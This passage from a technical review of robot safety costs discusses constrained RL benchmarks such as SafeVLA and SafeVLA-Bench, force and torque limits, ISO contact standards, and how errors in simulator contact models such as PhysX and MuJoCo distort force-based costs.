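- **Critical points:** the robot disturbs an unstable object. To find these, the code gives every object a tiny push, runs the physics briefly, notes which ones move too far and puts everything back.
- **Dangerous equipment:** the robot touches and disturbs an item on a list that includes gas and a handsaw.

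The code assigns a cost of 1 at the step where an event occurs if it can recognise the event from a single state and action, or only at the last step if the event unfolds over time. Training adds up the five costs and uses the usual multiplier, with a budget set at 20% of the cost incurred by a comparable robot trained for reward alone. For finding objects, this budget allowed about 2.3 unsafe steps per episode. It depends on how badly the reward-only robot behaved, not directly on how much harm a household would accept.

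| Task | Success, reward only | Success, with costs | Cost, reward only | Cost, with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

Across the three tasks, the total cost fell by 83.58%. *ShieldVLA* (2026) has since reported costs 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, using a different training method. The training homes mattered as well as the rules, because a robot can't learn much from a rule about fragile clusters if it never encounters one. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot to find objects in simple one-room scenes without the hazardous arrangements, its cost in the full test was 5.01 instead of 1.85.

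The total also does not show differences between the rules. In a breakdown by type, corners and blind spots made up 96% of the cost for the robot trained on reward alone. Training with costs cut corner events from 7.79 to 0.535 per episode, but events with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065. These last numbers are small, so the rise may be chance. But even a real rise would not count as a problem under the training objective, because touching a gas canister adds the same cost as bumping into a door in a tight corner. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for clarity and suggest weighting them by severity in real use. A separate budget for dangerous equipment would also help.

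### Harms that are not on the list

*TraCeS* makes the general objection that whoever writes a cost has to anticipate every unsafe behaviour. Some omissions are deliberate. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the vase at the first level carries no cost, but the ten vases at the second level do. The first level of Safety Gym's box-pushing task likewise includes a pillar that the robot can hit without incurring a cost. In the CRAX version, the robot must avoid hazards, but the block it pushes can pass through them at no cost. A policy can therefore incur no cost at these levels and still have learned to shove vases aside.

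*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for unlisted harms in existing robot tests that score only task success. It adds checks for events such as disturbed objects and the robot hitting itself, along with force and torque limits. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop episodes but broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of them. The checks still leave out heat, spilled liquid and closeness to people because they lack the necessary signals.

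To test beyond their own rules, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, suggest five further kinds of unsafe behaviour from recordings. The trained robot scored 0.53 on these, compared with 11.14 for the one trained on reward alone. But the original rules already covered 95% to 100% of the new events, so the test is good evidence that the rules covered most of what GPT-4 identified, but weak evidence that the robot would avoid a harm outside them.

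### Rules that a robot can satisfy without being safe

A rule usually measures something easier to calculate than harm. Fan and colleagues count an object as disturbed once it has moved more than 5 millimetres, and describe their thresholds as proxies. Their rule counts a glass that slides 6 millimetres across the middle of a table, but not one that moves 4 millimetres and ends up balanced on the edge. The hazard formula has a similar weakness because it treats the robot as a point. If a wide robot has a wheel inside the circle but its reference point is still outside, the formula gives a cost of zero.

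The rules in SafeVLA's published pseudocode may also miss more unusual kinds of unsafe behavior. The blind-spot rule applies only to objects that the robot has already seen, so a robot could lower this cost by looking around less. A collision with a visible cupboard in an open room falls under neither the blind-spot rule nor the corner rule. A single vase standing firmly on a table belongs to no cluster and isn't unstable, so knocking it off may break none of the five rules. The overlap with GPT-4's categories suggests that such cases were rare in the recordings, but they could become common if a policy earned more reward through them.

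### Costs that start at contact

A contact rule, such as those for pillars and vases, is easy to write and seldom disputed, but it marks only the failure set, so it gives no signal until the robot has already failed. SafeVLA's rules for events that unfold over time delay the signal further, because they assign the cost only when the event ends. If the robot bumps a shelf and a knife falls several steps later, the training algorithm has to determine which earlier movement caused the fall. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

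Since the simulator provides every distance, a programmer can start the cost earlier by adding a margin. A fixed margin is hard to choose because the stopping distance, $v^2/(2a)$, depends on the speed $v$ and the braking $a$. The table-clearing arm needs 25 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second, but only about 6 from half that speed. A 25-centimetre margin gives false alarms whenever the arm approaches slowly, and it is too short when the arm carries the heavy jug. The programmer can put the formula into the cost so that the margin changes with speed, but the code then also needs data on what the arm is carrying.

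## Force, torque and handling limits written by hand

A contact rule, which counts every touch as unsafe, doesn't work for a robot that wipes tables or climbs stairs, because the robot has to touch things to do its job. Its safety cost has to depend on how hard it presses, how far it tilts a cup or how much torque its motors produce. The code can still read these values from the simulator, but somebody has to choose the limits.

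### From a limit to a cost

To turn a physical limit into a cost, the programmer picks a quantity, a threshold and a way to combine violations over time. Suppose an arm works beside a cupboard for 100 steps with a force limit of 200 newtons (N). In one episode, it hits the cupboard once with 500 N and otherwise doesn't touch it. In another, it leans on the cupboard with 210 N for 20 steps.

| Way of combining | One hard blow | Long push |
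|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 1 | 1 |
| Share of steps over the limit | 1% | 20% |
| Sum of the excess | 300 N | 200 N |
| Peak excess | 300 N | 10 N |
| Average force | 5 N | 42 N |

The long push is 20 times as bad as the blow when measured by the share of steps, but the blow is 30 times as bad when measured by peak excess. A 200 N limit on average force would allow both. Peak excess suits damage that happens at once, such as a cracked glass, while a sum suits damage that builds up, such as wear on a motor.

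Limiting peak force takes some extra work because a CMDP adds up costs over time steps. The code can add a cost only when the force exceeds its previous maximum, and set that cost to the amount of the increase. The policy's state must then include the previous maximum.

### Eleven limits for walking robots

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used 11 limits to train seven simulated legged robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms. Engineers usually balance many reward terms, often ten or more, to make a robot walk naturally and safely. Kim and colleagues kept three reward terms and turned the other requirements into constraints.

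Six of the limits are probabilistic, meaning they restrict how often something happens. They cover joint angles, joint speeds, joint torques, contact by any body part other than the feet, the height and tilt of the body, and the timing of footfalls. The other five restrict the average of unwanted body movement, the speed of a foot while it touches the ground, how high the feet rise (a minimum and a maximum), and asymmetry between left and right.

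The torque cost at each step is the share of joints outside their permitted torque range, and its average must stay below 0.025. Kim and colleagues chose a small positive limit because a policy that acts partly at random can rarely reach zero. On a robot with 12 joints, this limit still allows one joint to exceed its torque range on almost 30% of steps if the other 11 never do. A separate cost limit for each joint would prevent that. Kim and colleagues divide the per-step limit by $1-\gamma$ to get a limit for the whole episode, which is 2.5 with a discount of 0.99.

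A limit on the average works for foot speed, since a foot on slippery ground will always slide a little. But an average can also hide failures. A robot that must lift its feet 7 centimetres on average could lift them 14 centimetres half the time and drag them the other half.

The code reads the torque and speed limits from the file that describes the robot to the simulator, but Kim and colleagues chose the range of hip angles for Atlas, a two-legged robot, after watching online videos of it walking. All seven robots met their limits in simulation. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, a real four-legged robot had costs of 0.007 for joint angles, 0.001 for speeds and 0.002 for torques. Its sensors could not directly check the other limits.

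### Violations that may end the episode

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, do without a budget or a multiplier. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, gives each violation a chance of ending the robot's reward for the rest of the episode. The probability is

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right),$$

where $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest excess in each recent batch of training data. The designer sets $p_i^{\max}$, the highest probability that limit $i$ can produce. The simulation doesn't actually stop. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1-\delta$, which has the same effect on average.

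Chane-Sane and colleagues tested this on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motor torque should not exceed 3 newton-metres (N·m). If a knee reaches 3.6 N·m, the excess is 0.6 N·m. With a running average of the largest excess of 1.2 N·m and $p^{\max}$ of 0.25, $\delta$ is 0.125, and the robot keeps 87.5% of the reward it would have earned from that step on. After twenty such steps it keeps 7%. The method needs rewards that are never negative, because with negative rewards the robot could gain by ending the episode early.

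As the robot improves, the largest excess shrinks, so the same 0.6 N·m may later produce the full 0.25. This continues to push the robot to improve, but it also means that $\delta$ does not measure how dangerous a violation is. And since only the largest probability is used, a robot that is already stamping too hard can commit smaller violations at the same step without further penalty.

For limits that the robot should never break, $p^{\max}$ is 1. These cover collisions of the knees or body and foot forces above 50 N. For the rest, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The comparison with stricter enforcement, on flat ground in simulation, shows why:

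| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends the episode | 0 | not applicable |
| $p^{\max}=1$ for every limit | 0 | not applicable |
| A version of P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |

Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates at least one of the more than 60 constraint terms, so under the strictest rule it never earns a reward to learn from. Their comparison with P3O is less conclusive, because they wrote the P3O implementation themselves and it struggled to converge until they turned two of the limits into rewards.

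Some limits also make sense only on certain terrain. On flat ground the robot had to keep its body level, but to climb a platform it has to tilt. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore switched off such limits on rough terrain. With the limits left on, the real robot's success rate on stairs, a slope and a platform fell from 79.4% to 34.4%, and it spent more time over its torque limit. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to robots that use a depth camera, and the real Solo-12 cleared obstacles 1.5 times its own height.

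### Where contact limits come from

Unlike a motor's torque limit, a limit on contact with people depends on the person. Designers can look up such limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) for industrial robots that work alongside people. It lists maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. The limits draw on a University of Mainz study that measured the onset of pain in 100 people across 29 areas of the body.

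The permitted force also depends on whether the body part can move away. Under the definitions that Certifico reproduces, contact is quasi-static if the robot can clamp a body part against something else, and transient if the body part can recoil or retract. The table-clearing arm makes transient contact if it knocks a hand sideways, and quasi-static contact if it presses the hand onto the table. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots compares transient contact to a bump and quasi-static contact to a squeeze, and says that people can tolerate much more force in a bump. She describes the limits as conservative thresholds for pain.

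Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that ISO/TS 15066 defines types of contact in ways that contradict each other, so two assessors could classify the same contact differently. A programmer who turns the specification's limits into a cost would have to choose one interpretation. The cost would also have to account for which part of the body the robot touches, over what area, and whether anything is behind that body part, none of which a single force threshold includes.

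In 2025, ISO moved most of the 2016 specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. The standard's contents list places the contact limits in an annex marked "informative", meaning guidance, while the annex on safe distances is "normative", meaning binding (ISO, 2025). The standard covers workplaces where the only people near the robot are working adults, and it explicitly excludes consumer products for household use (ISO, 2025). The 2016 specification doesn't apply to household robots either, though ISO notes that its safety principles can be useful in other areas of robotics.

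### Eight limits for robots in simulated kitchens

SafeVLA-Bench, the set of checks by Fan and colleagues, borrows from these sources to judge vision-language-action models. It has eight kinds of limit:

| What the code checks | Limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Largest force in any contact | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
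| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm | Boundary between a touch and a push, with SafeVLA as a reference |
| Tilt of a held object | 15° | Cautious sign of a spill |
| Slip of a held object | 2 cm | Sign that the grip is failing |
| Torque in any arm joint | 87 N·m | Rating of the Franka Panda arm |
| Arm touching itself | Never | Shape of the robot |

The torque limit matches the rating of the arm's four strongest joints. The wrist joints are rated for only 12 N·m, so one could reach seven times its rating without breaking the limit. No policy broke the torque or slip limits in 22,500 recorded episodes, so only the other six of the eight limits affected the results.

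Not every limit makes sense for every task. For example, a robot has to tilt a wine bottle by about 60 degrees to put it into a rack. Fan and colleagues therefore tag each task and activate a limit only if the task has all of the limit's required tags and none of its excluding tags. An empty bowl has the tag "non_spillable", which switches off the tilt limit. Each task has three to seven active limits.

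These rules avoid false alarms but also miss some hazards, because a tag applies to the whole episode. In one task, the robot has to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it. Turning the knob counts as moving an object, so the tags switch off the 5 mm limit. If the robot then shoves something aside while placing the pot, the shove won't count as a violation of that limit.

An episode is unsafe if the robot breaks any active limit at any time. Fan and colleagues also score severity by how far the peak value exceeds the limit. For forces, the score rises from 0 at 200 N to 1 at 400 N and stays at 1 above that. The episode's score is its highest severity across all limits. On LIBERO's tabletop tasks, the most successful policies were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365's kitchen tasks, nine policies broke a limit in 38% to 56% of their successful episodes. The policy with the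 highest success rate on those tasks, 81.9%, ranked sixth for safety.

In the kitchen task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by each of the nine policies broke at least one limit. The policies may be needlessly rough, or the task may be hard to do without firm contact. Fan and colleagues do not determine which.

The recordings also show why it matters how violations are combined. In a typical tabletop episode with excessive force, the force stayed above 200 N for a single step of 50 milliseconds. An object the robot pushed out of place typically counted as displaced for 42 steps, because the code compares its current position with its starting position. A training cost that added 1 for every unsafe step would therefore be 42 times as high for a nudged plate as for a blow above 200 N.

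The labels can also improve a policy. Fan and colleagues recorded 1,600 episodes of the VLA π0.5 on ten bowl-placing tasks. They formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success that began from the same state, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell slightly from 99.5% to 98.7%. The safety rate varied considerably between runs, at 88.5%, 89.5% and 94.5%. Nearly all the unsafe successes in the training data were labeled unsafe because they broke the 5 mm limit, so the result is evidence that the model learned to disturb fewer objects, but not that it learned to use less force.

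### How much the thresholds matter

Fan and colleagues scored the same recordings again with different limits. The share of safe episodes, averaged over all policies, changed as follows:

| Limits | Tabletop tasks | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| Force 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| Force 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |
| Object movement 50 mm | 84.5% | 49.3% |
| Tilt 30° | 79.1% | 53.0% |
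| Torque 176 N·m | 78.1% | 49.1% |

In the kitchens, the policies look safe about a quarter or about three quarters of the time, depending on the force limit. On the tabletop tasks, 64% of the force violations disappeared when Fan and colleagues counted only those that lasted at least two steps.

The ranking of the policies changed less. Across six moderate changes to the limits, its average correlation with the original ranking was 0.84, where 1 means the same order. The average fell to 0.75 without the many comparisons in which the new limit changed nothing. With the force limit at 500 N, none of the five task groups kept the same single safest policy. So the benchmark gives a rough idea of which policies are safer, but its percentages depend heavily on the 200 N force limit.

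### A pain limit applied to furniture

Fan and colleagues took their thresholds from outside sources rather than from the behaviour of the policies they were testing, so they could not tune the thresholds to favour one policy. Anyone who disagrees with a threshold can look up its source and score the recordings again with a different one.

The 200 N limit is easy to audit, but it doesn't measure harm in these scenes, because it derives from research on human pain and the scenes contain no people. A solid cupboard might take 300 N without a scratch, while a wine glass might break at a small fraction of that. Used as a training cost, the limit would penalize harmless contact with the cupboard and miss the hazard to the glass, even if simulated forces matched real ones exactly. It would not be a good general limit for people either, since it ignores which body part is involved and whether the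 person can pull away. Sharp objects are another problem, and in Control Design, Nelson Shea asks whether a robot with limited force is still acceptable if it is handling a knife.

Stable rankings don't answer this objection, because two force limits can rank policies in the same order and both be wrong about what breaks.

Fan and colleagues were stricter about a ninth limit they tried, on torque where the robot touches something. It was easy to add, and it flagged 4.0% to 6.5% of episodes for three policies. They left it out of the scores because its 87 N·m threshold was a rating for the robot's joints, which is a poor guide to loads at a point of contact. The 200 N limit has a similar weakness, though it at least applies to the same quantity as its source. The 3 N·m limit for Solo-12 is easier to defend because it applies to the motors it is meant to protect.

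A better cost for a kitchen would have separate limits for different objects. SafeVLA-Bench includes an optional limit of 50 N for fragile objects, but the main results don't use it. Fan and colleagues also describe another benchmark, OopsieVerse, which converts forces, heat and liquid into damage to each object. Someone still has to decide by hand how much each object can withstand.

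## Contact errors in simulators and the gap to real collisions

A safety cost based on force is only as accurate as the force value it uses. In simulation, that force comes from the physics engine, the program that calculates how objects move and what happens when they touch. Engines simplify contact to run fast, and their users mostly check whether objects move plausibly. Even when the movement is plausible, the computed forces can be far too high, far too low or entirely false.

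### How an engine finds a contact and computes its force

Most engines used in robotics treat objects as rigid and advance time in steps of a few milliseconds. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, divide each step into three stages:

1. **Find the contacts.** The engine represents objects by convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, and splits anything more complicated into convex pieces. For nearby pieces, it calculates how far apart they are or how deeply they overlap.
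2. **Compute the forces.** It looks for forces that stop the objects from moving further into each other and that obey the laws of friction.
3. **Move everything.** It applies the forces for the length of one step and updates all speeds and positions.

A glass moving at 1 metre per second travels 4 millimetres in a 4-millisecond simulation step, so it can be just above the table at one step and slightly inside it at the next. Small overlaps like this are unavoidable, and physics engines differ in how they remove them.

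For two surfaces in contact, let $\lambda_N$ be the force pushing them apart, $v_N$ the speed at which they separate, $\lambda_T$ the friction force and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. For rigid objects that don't bounce, the main conditions are

$$\lambda_N\ge 0,\qquad v_N\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_N\,v_N=0,\qquad \|\lambda_T\|\le\mu\,\lambda_N .$$

Two surfaces in contact can push on each other but not pull, and they can't move into each other. The push ends once they separate. Friction can't exceed a fixed fraction of the push, and when the surfaces slide, it acts opposite to the direction of sliding.

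These conditions are hard to solve exactly and may have many solutions. When a cube rests on its four bottom corners, for instance, the friction forces at the corners can pull against one another without moving the cube. Le Lidec and colleagues found that solvers which handle one contact at a time tend to return such extra forces, and they warn that a real force sensor might not show them. The cube behaves correctly, but a cost computed from the force at each corner is too high. Adding the forces between the cube and the table as vectors before comparing the total with the limit would cancel the extra forces.

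### One blow, four different forces

Suppose the moving part of the table-clearing arm acts like a 1 kg body and hits a cupboard at 1 metre per second. If the contact behaves like a spring without damping, the body stops when the spring has absorbed all its energy. Setting $\tfrac12 mv^2=\tfrac12 kx^2$, where $k$ is the stiffness and $x$ the compression, gives a peak force of

$$F=kx=v\sqrt{km}.$$

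Raising the spring's stiffness from 10,000 to 100,000 newtons per metre (N/m) reduces its peak compression from 10 millimetres to about 3 millimetres and increases the peak force from 100 N to 316 N.

An engine can also stop the body within a single time step. The average force over the step is then the body's momentum divided by the length of the step, $mv/\Delta t$, which is 500 N for a 2-millisecond step and 100 N for a 10-millisecond step.

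| Contact setting | Force at 1 m/s | Fastest blow within 200 N |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, 10,000 N/m | 100 N | 2 m/s |
| Spring, 100,000 N/m | 316 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Stopped in one 2 ms step | 500 N | 0.4 m/s |
| Stopped in one 10 ms step | 100 N | 2 m/s |

The arm, the cupboard and the speed are the same in every row, but the impact force exceeds the 200 N limit in two of them. The force from a steady push is less sensitive to the settings that differ between rows. If the arm presses on the cupboard with 210 N and nothing moves, the contact force has to balance the push, so any engine that solves the problem well should compute about 210 N.

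A safety cost can also miss a collision if the code reads the force too rarely. LIBERO's tabletop tasks use 2-millisecond physics steps and 25 steps per action, so each action lasts 50 milliseconds. On the stiffer spring, the force stays above 200 N for only about 5.6 milliseconds. If the code reads the force once per action, it will detect a force above 200 N in about one collision in nine. The code should instead record the highest force over all the physics steps in each action.

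### Soft contact in MuJoCo and hard contact in PhysX

MuJoCo is an engine popular in reinforcement learning, and it makes contacts soft. When two objects overlap, the solver aims for an acceleration that pushes them apart gradually. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, which describes a simulator that follows MuJoCo's convention, gives the target as

$$a_{\text{ref}}=-b\,\dot\phi-k\,\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the size of the violation, here the overlap, and $\dot\phi$ is its rate of change. The user chooses a time constant, roughly the time in which the overlap should disappear, and the engine derives $k$ and $b$ from it. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, from the documentation of another engine that can use MuJoCo's solver, lists a default of 0.02 seconds. Stopping the 1 kg body in about that time takes an average force of roughly 50 N.

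The formula describes an acceleration, so its $k$ is not the stiffness of a material. Genesis scales the contact stiffness so that light and heavy objects respond alike. A real cupboard's stiffness does not depend on the mass of what hits it, and a body four times as heavy would hit it with twice the peak force, because $F$ grows with $\sqrt m$. If the simulated contact slows both bodies in the same way, the heavier one produces about four times the force. A setting that gives the right force for an empty gripper can therefore be wrong for one holding a full jug.

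NVIDIA's PhysX engine uses hard contacts, pushing overlapping objects apart within one time step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. The push is hardly noticeable for an overlap of a fraction of a millimetre, but removing a 20-millimetre overlap in a 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 5 metres per second.

### What each simplification gives up

Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the main contact solvers in one program, so that differences in the results came from how each solver handled contact and not from the rest of each engine. In several tests, a simulated cube slid across a flat surface.

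| Approach | Used in | What it gives up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction limits with corners | Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | Equal friction in all directions | The cube drifted off its straight path |
| Convex approximation | MuJoCo, Drake | The rule that separating surfaces stop pushing | The cube bounced and lost the wrong amount of energy |
| RaiSim's rule | RaiSim | Friction directly against the sliding | The cube lost too little energy |
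| Full conditions | Research solvers | None of the conditions, but the solver may fail to finish | The energy matched theory closely |

The convex approximation makes a sliding object push on a surface before touching it, at a distance of $\Delta t\,\mu$ times the sliding speed. With a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.4 and a speed of 1 metre per second, that distance is 0.4 millimetres for a time step $\Delta t$ of 1 millisecond and 4 millimetres for a step of 10 milliseconds. A robot wiping a table could therefore incur a force cost before its cloth reaches the surface.

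MuJoCo's *Computation*, the engine's own account of its method, describes these effects as undesirable but numerically small. It also argues that some are realistic, because all materials give a little and a soft surface keeps pushing while it springs back. MuJoCo doesn't allow perfectly hard contact because it needs some softness to calculate unique forces.

Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo sets the amount of softness to make the calculation easier, without physical justification. A real cupboard does give a little, but not by the amount that is convenient for the solver. The amount matters for a force cost. In their simulation of the four-legged Solo-12 robot, the normal forces at the feet varied in proportion to the softness setting. Softness along the ground also removed dry friction, so a robot that should have stood still swayed sideways.

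The choice of contact model matters little on flat ground with good grip, where a simulated Solo-12 reached nearly the same speed with every model Le Lidec and colleagues used. On slippery ground with bumps of about 10 centimetres, the speeds soon diverged. Even the model that enforces the full contact conditions was sometimes inaccurate there, because its solver ran out of iterations. Solvers that handle one contact at a time also failed when a 1,000 kg cube rested on a 1 gram cube, because of the large difference in mass.

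### Contacts that do not exist

An engine can also compute a large force for a contact that never happened. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found many such cases with SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step of a simulated test. It flags any object that suddenly moves faster after a contact than gravity or the robot could have made it move. It can also replay an episode exactly, or repeat it with one setting changed.

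In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, a simulated two-armed robot has to put a can into a basket. In one episode, the robot placed the can correctly and let go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it, and the can flew out of the basket. The physics engine, PhysX, had calculated that the can was 27.5 millimetres deep in the basket's wall, but the two pieces it treated as colliding were 21 millimetres apart. Zhou and colleagues recorded 99 such events in this task, with a median false overlap of 21.5 millimetres.

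The error comes from a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. To find the closest points of two shapes, the engine builds small triangles and discards any that look too thin to be useful. The threshold doesn't adjust to the size of the objects, so the engine discards even a right-angled triangle with sides of 1.8 centimetres. It then stops with the wrong points and may choose the far side of a thin wall. In that case, it reports the gap plus the thickness of the wall piece as an overlap, which the solver removes within one step.

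Most of these contact errors happened when a robot placed something in a thin-walled container. Zhou and colleagues tested LingBot-VA, a robot policy that predicts future video along with its actions. On the five container tasks where the errors were concentrated, 40 of its 44 failures included a contact error, compared with 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. An error doesn't always cause a failure, since some cans landed back in the basket. But RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way.

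A separate stress test compared how the engines remove an overlap once it exists. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket without a robot, in 300 positions that nearly all overlapped the wall, and counted how often the engine threw it out:

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
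| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default (20 ms) | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, 8 ms time constant | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

In PhysX, the share thrown stayed at 90% when the can was ten times as heavy or the solver ran more iterations. MuJoCo's advantage depends on its soft contacts, so it shrinks as they get stiffer. A designer who shortens MuJoCo's time constant to get more realistic forces on a hard cupboard may therefore also get more thrown objects.

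Once Zhou and colleagues had found the cause of the false contacts, they fixed them simply by replacing the threshold with the much smaller one from PhysX 5.4.0. In new episodes of the five container tasks, LingBot-VA's successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100, and the number of episodes with an error fell from 12 to none. On 39 other tasks, its successes barely changed, from 721 to 719 out of 780.

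The repair doesn't fix every case. In a test where a heavy cube landed on a light one, PhysX shot the light cube away at 63 metres per second with either threshold, because the cubes really did overlap. On RoboDojo, another set of robot tasks, PhysX runs on a graphics processor and produces false contacts for a reason unrelated to the threshold. The false contact disappeared in the two cases that Zhou and colleagues re-ran on an ordinary processor.

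### Simulated collisions against real ones

An engine without such errors may still get real collisions wrong. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared three engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They adjusted each engine's friction, stiffness and damping until the simulated cube followed the real one as closely as possible.

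| Engine | Position error, share of cube width | Rotation error | Best friction setting (measured: 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

MuJoCo, Drake and Bullet all reproduced the general motion well. They were worse at bounces, and in Drake and Bullet the simulated cube sometimes slid when the real one bounced and landed on another face. MuJoCo produced longer contacts with lower peak forces than the other two, and no setting reduced its average error further. So even when fitted to the same tosses, the engines produced different contact forces, which a force cost would be calculated from.

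Acosta and colleagues simulated 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. They fed the recorded motor torques into each engine and compared the 50 milliseconds around landing. Both engines closely matched the body's vertical motion. When the real robot landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated one twisted too much, possibly because the engines treat each contact as a point, whereas a real foot touches the ground over a patch that resists twisting.

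A wide range of contact settings reproduced the landings about equally well, and MuJoCo's results barely depended on stiffness. Acosta and colleagues see this as good news because designers don't need to identify the settings precisely. It is more worrying for a force cost, because a short, hard landing and a longer, softer one can change the robot's speed by the same amount while their peak forces differ severalfold. Recordings of motion may therefore be unable to show which force is right, and Acosta and colleagues didn't measure the contact forces.

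*LABIT* (Schempp, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated forces with real ones. A real robot arm with a force sensor at its wrist assembled a model of an e-bike motor, and a MuJoCo simulation repeated the work at the same movement speeds. The comparison covered four operations: inserting a gear wheel, fitting the top of the housing, inserting a plug and driving a screw. The simulation reproduced the timing of the contacts and roughly how strong they were, but it lacked the sideways forces measured on the real robot.

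They give several explanations. Parts could be millimetres away from their simulated positions, so different surfaces touched first. The real gripper also held parts at slightly different angles. They had used standard values for stiffness, damping and friction without measuring them. The time constant was 16 milliseconds for plastic and 1 millisecond for steel. For the 1 kg body at 1 metre per second, the average stopping force would be about 60 N on plastic and 1,000 N on steel, so a wrong time constant could easily change whether an impact exceeds the limit.

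The comparison also leaves out hard impacts, because Schempp and colleagues kept forces low to protect the parts and moved the robot slowly for safety. Their results are encouraging for a limit on gentle insertion forces, but they provide little evidence about an arm that hits a cupboard.

Removing false contacts may not bring a simulator much closer to reality. Zhou and colleagues compared eight policies' simulated results on RoboDojo with their published results on real robots. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.81 both before and after the team removed the episodes with errors. One policy, X-VLA, succeeded in 15.8% of simulated episodes but only 3.3% of real ones, and removing the episodes with errors raised its simulated score slightly. The errors mostly occurred in episodes that would have failed anyway, so they did not explain the gap.

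The results look better on RoboTwin, where the repaired engine raised the correlation between simulated and real rankings of five policies from 0.40 to 0.97. But each policy had only 30 real trials, and two pairs of neighbouring policies in the ranking were one success apart, so a few different outcomes could have changed the order.

### From a wrong force to a wrong policy

Zhou and colleagues measured whether robots completed their tasks. They didn't train a robot with a safety cost, so any claim about how these errors would affect such a robot is an inference.

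A phantom force acts as a false alarm that tends to appear just as the robot finishes its task. In the can-and-basket task, 37 of LingBot-VA's 90 episodes contained an error. If a cost counted each of those episodes as one violation, the average cost per episode would be 0.41 even if the robot did nothing unsafe. With a budget of 0.1, the multiplier would rise until the robot learned to release the can without triggering the error, or stopped releasing it.

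Whether a phantom force exceeds a given limit depends on the object. The can weighs 10 grams, and its typical change in speed, 4.36 metres per second in one step, takes an average force of 11 N. The same change in speed would take 1,090 N for a 1 kg jug. In a RoboDojo task, a false contact on a 60-gram tube produced an impulse of 1.08 newton-seconds at one point, or 270 N over a 4-millisecond step. A rule that limits every contact to 200 N would count this as a violation, even though the robot had already let go of the tube.

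Errors in objects' starting positions can distort a rule about how far objects move. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states, Zhou and colleagues found objects partly inside the floor or table, by up to 37.7 millimetres. MuJoCo pushes them out, and they come to rest before the robot acts. A rule that measured movement from the stored positions could therefore count an object as displaced by more than 5 millimetres before the robot had moved. The code should record the reference positions after everything has settled.

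Phantom forces probably don't explain most of the violations that SafeVLA-Bench reports. Its tasks run on MuJoCo, where Zhou and colleagues found errors in only 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa kitchen episodes. But SimuGuard checks for objects that fly off, so it would not flag a false spike in the force between an arm and a fixed cupboard.

When a simulator leaves out a contact force, a safety cost based on that force misses the hazard. In RoboLab, another set of tasks, some objects passed straight through the gripper's fingers. A robot trained with such an error can learn to squeeze a hand or a glass through a gap that doesn't exist, and the cost stays at zero because the engine detects no contact. Zhou and colleagues point to earlier work in which reinforcement learning agents exploited such bugs. The sideways forces missing from Schempp and colleagues' simulation could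 have a milder effect. A robot trained there under a limit on sideways force would have little reason to line up a plug carefully, and might jam it on real hardware.

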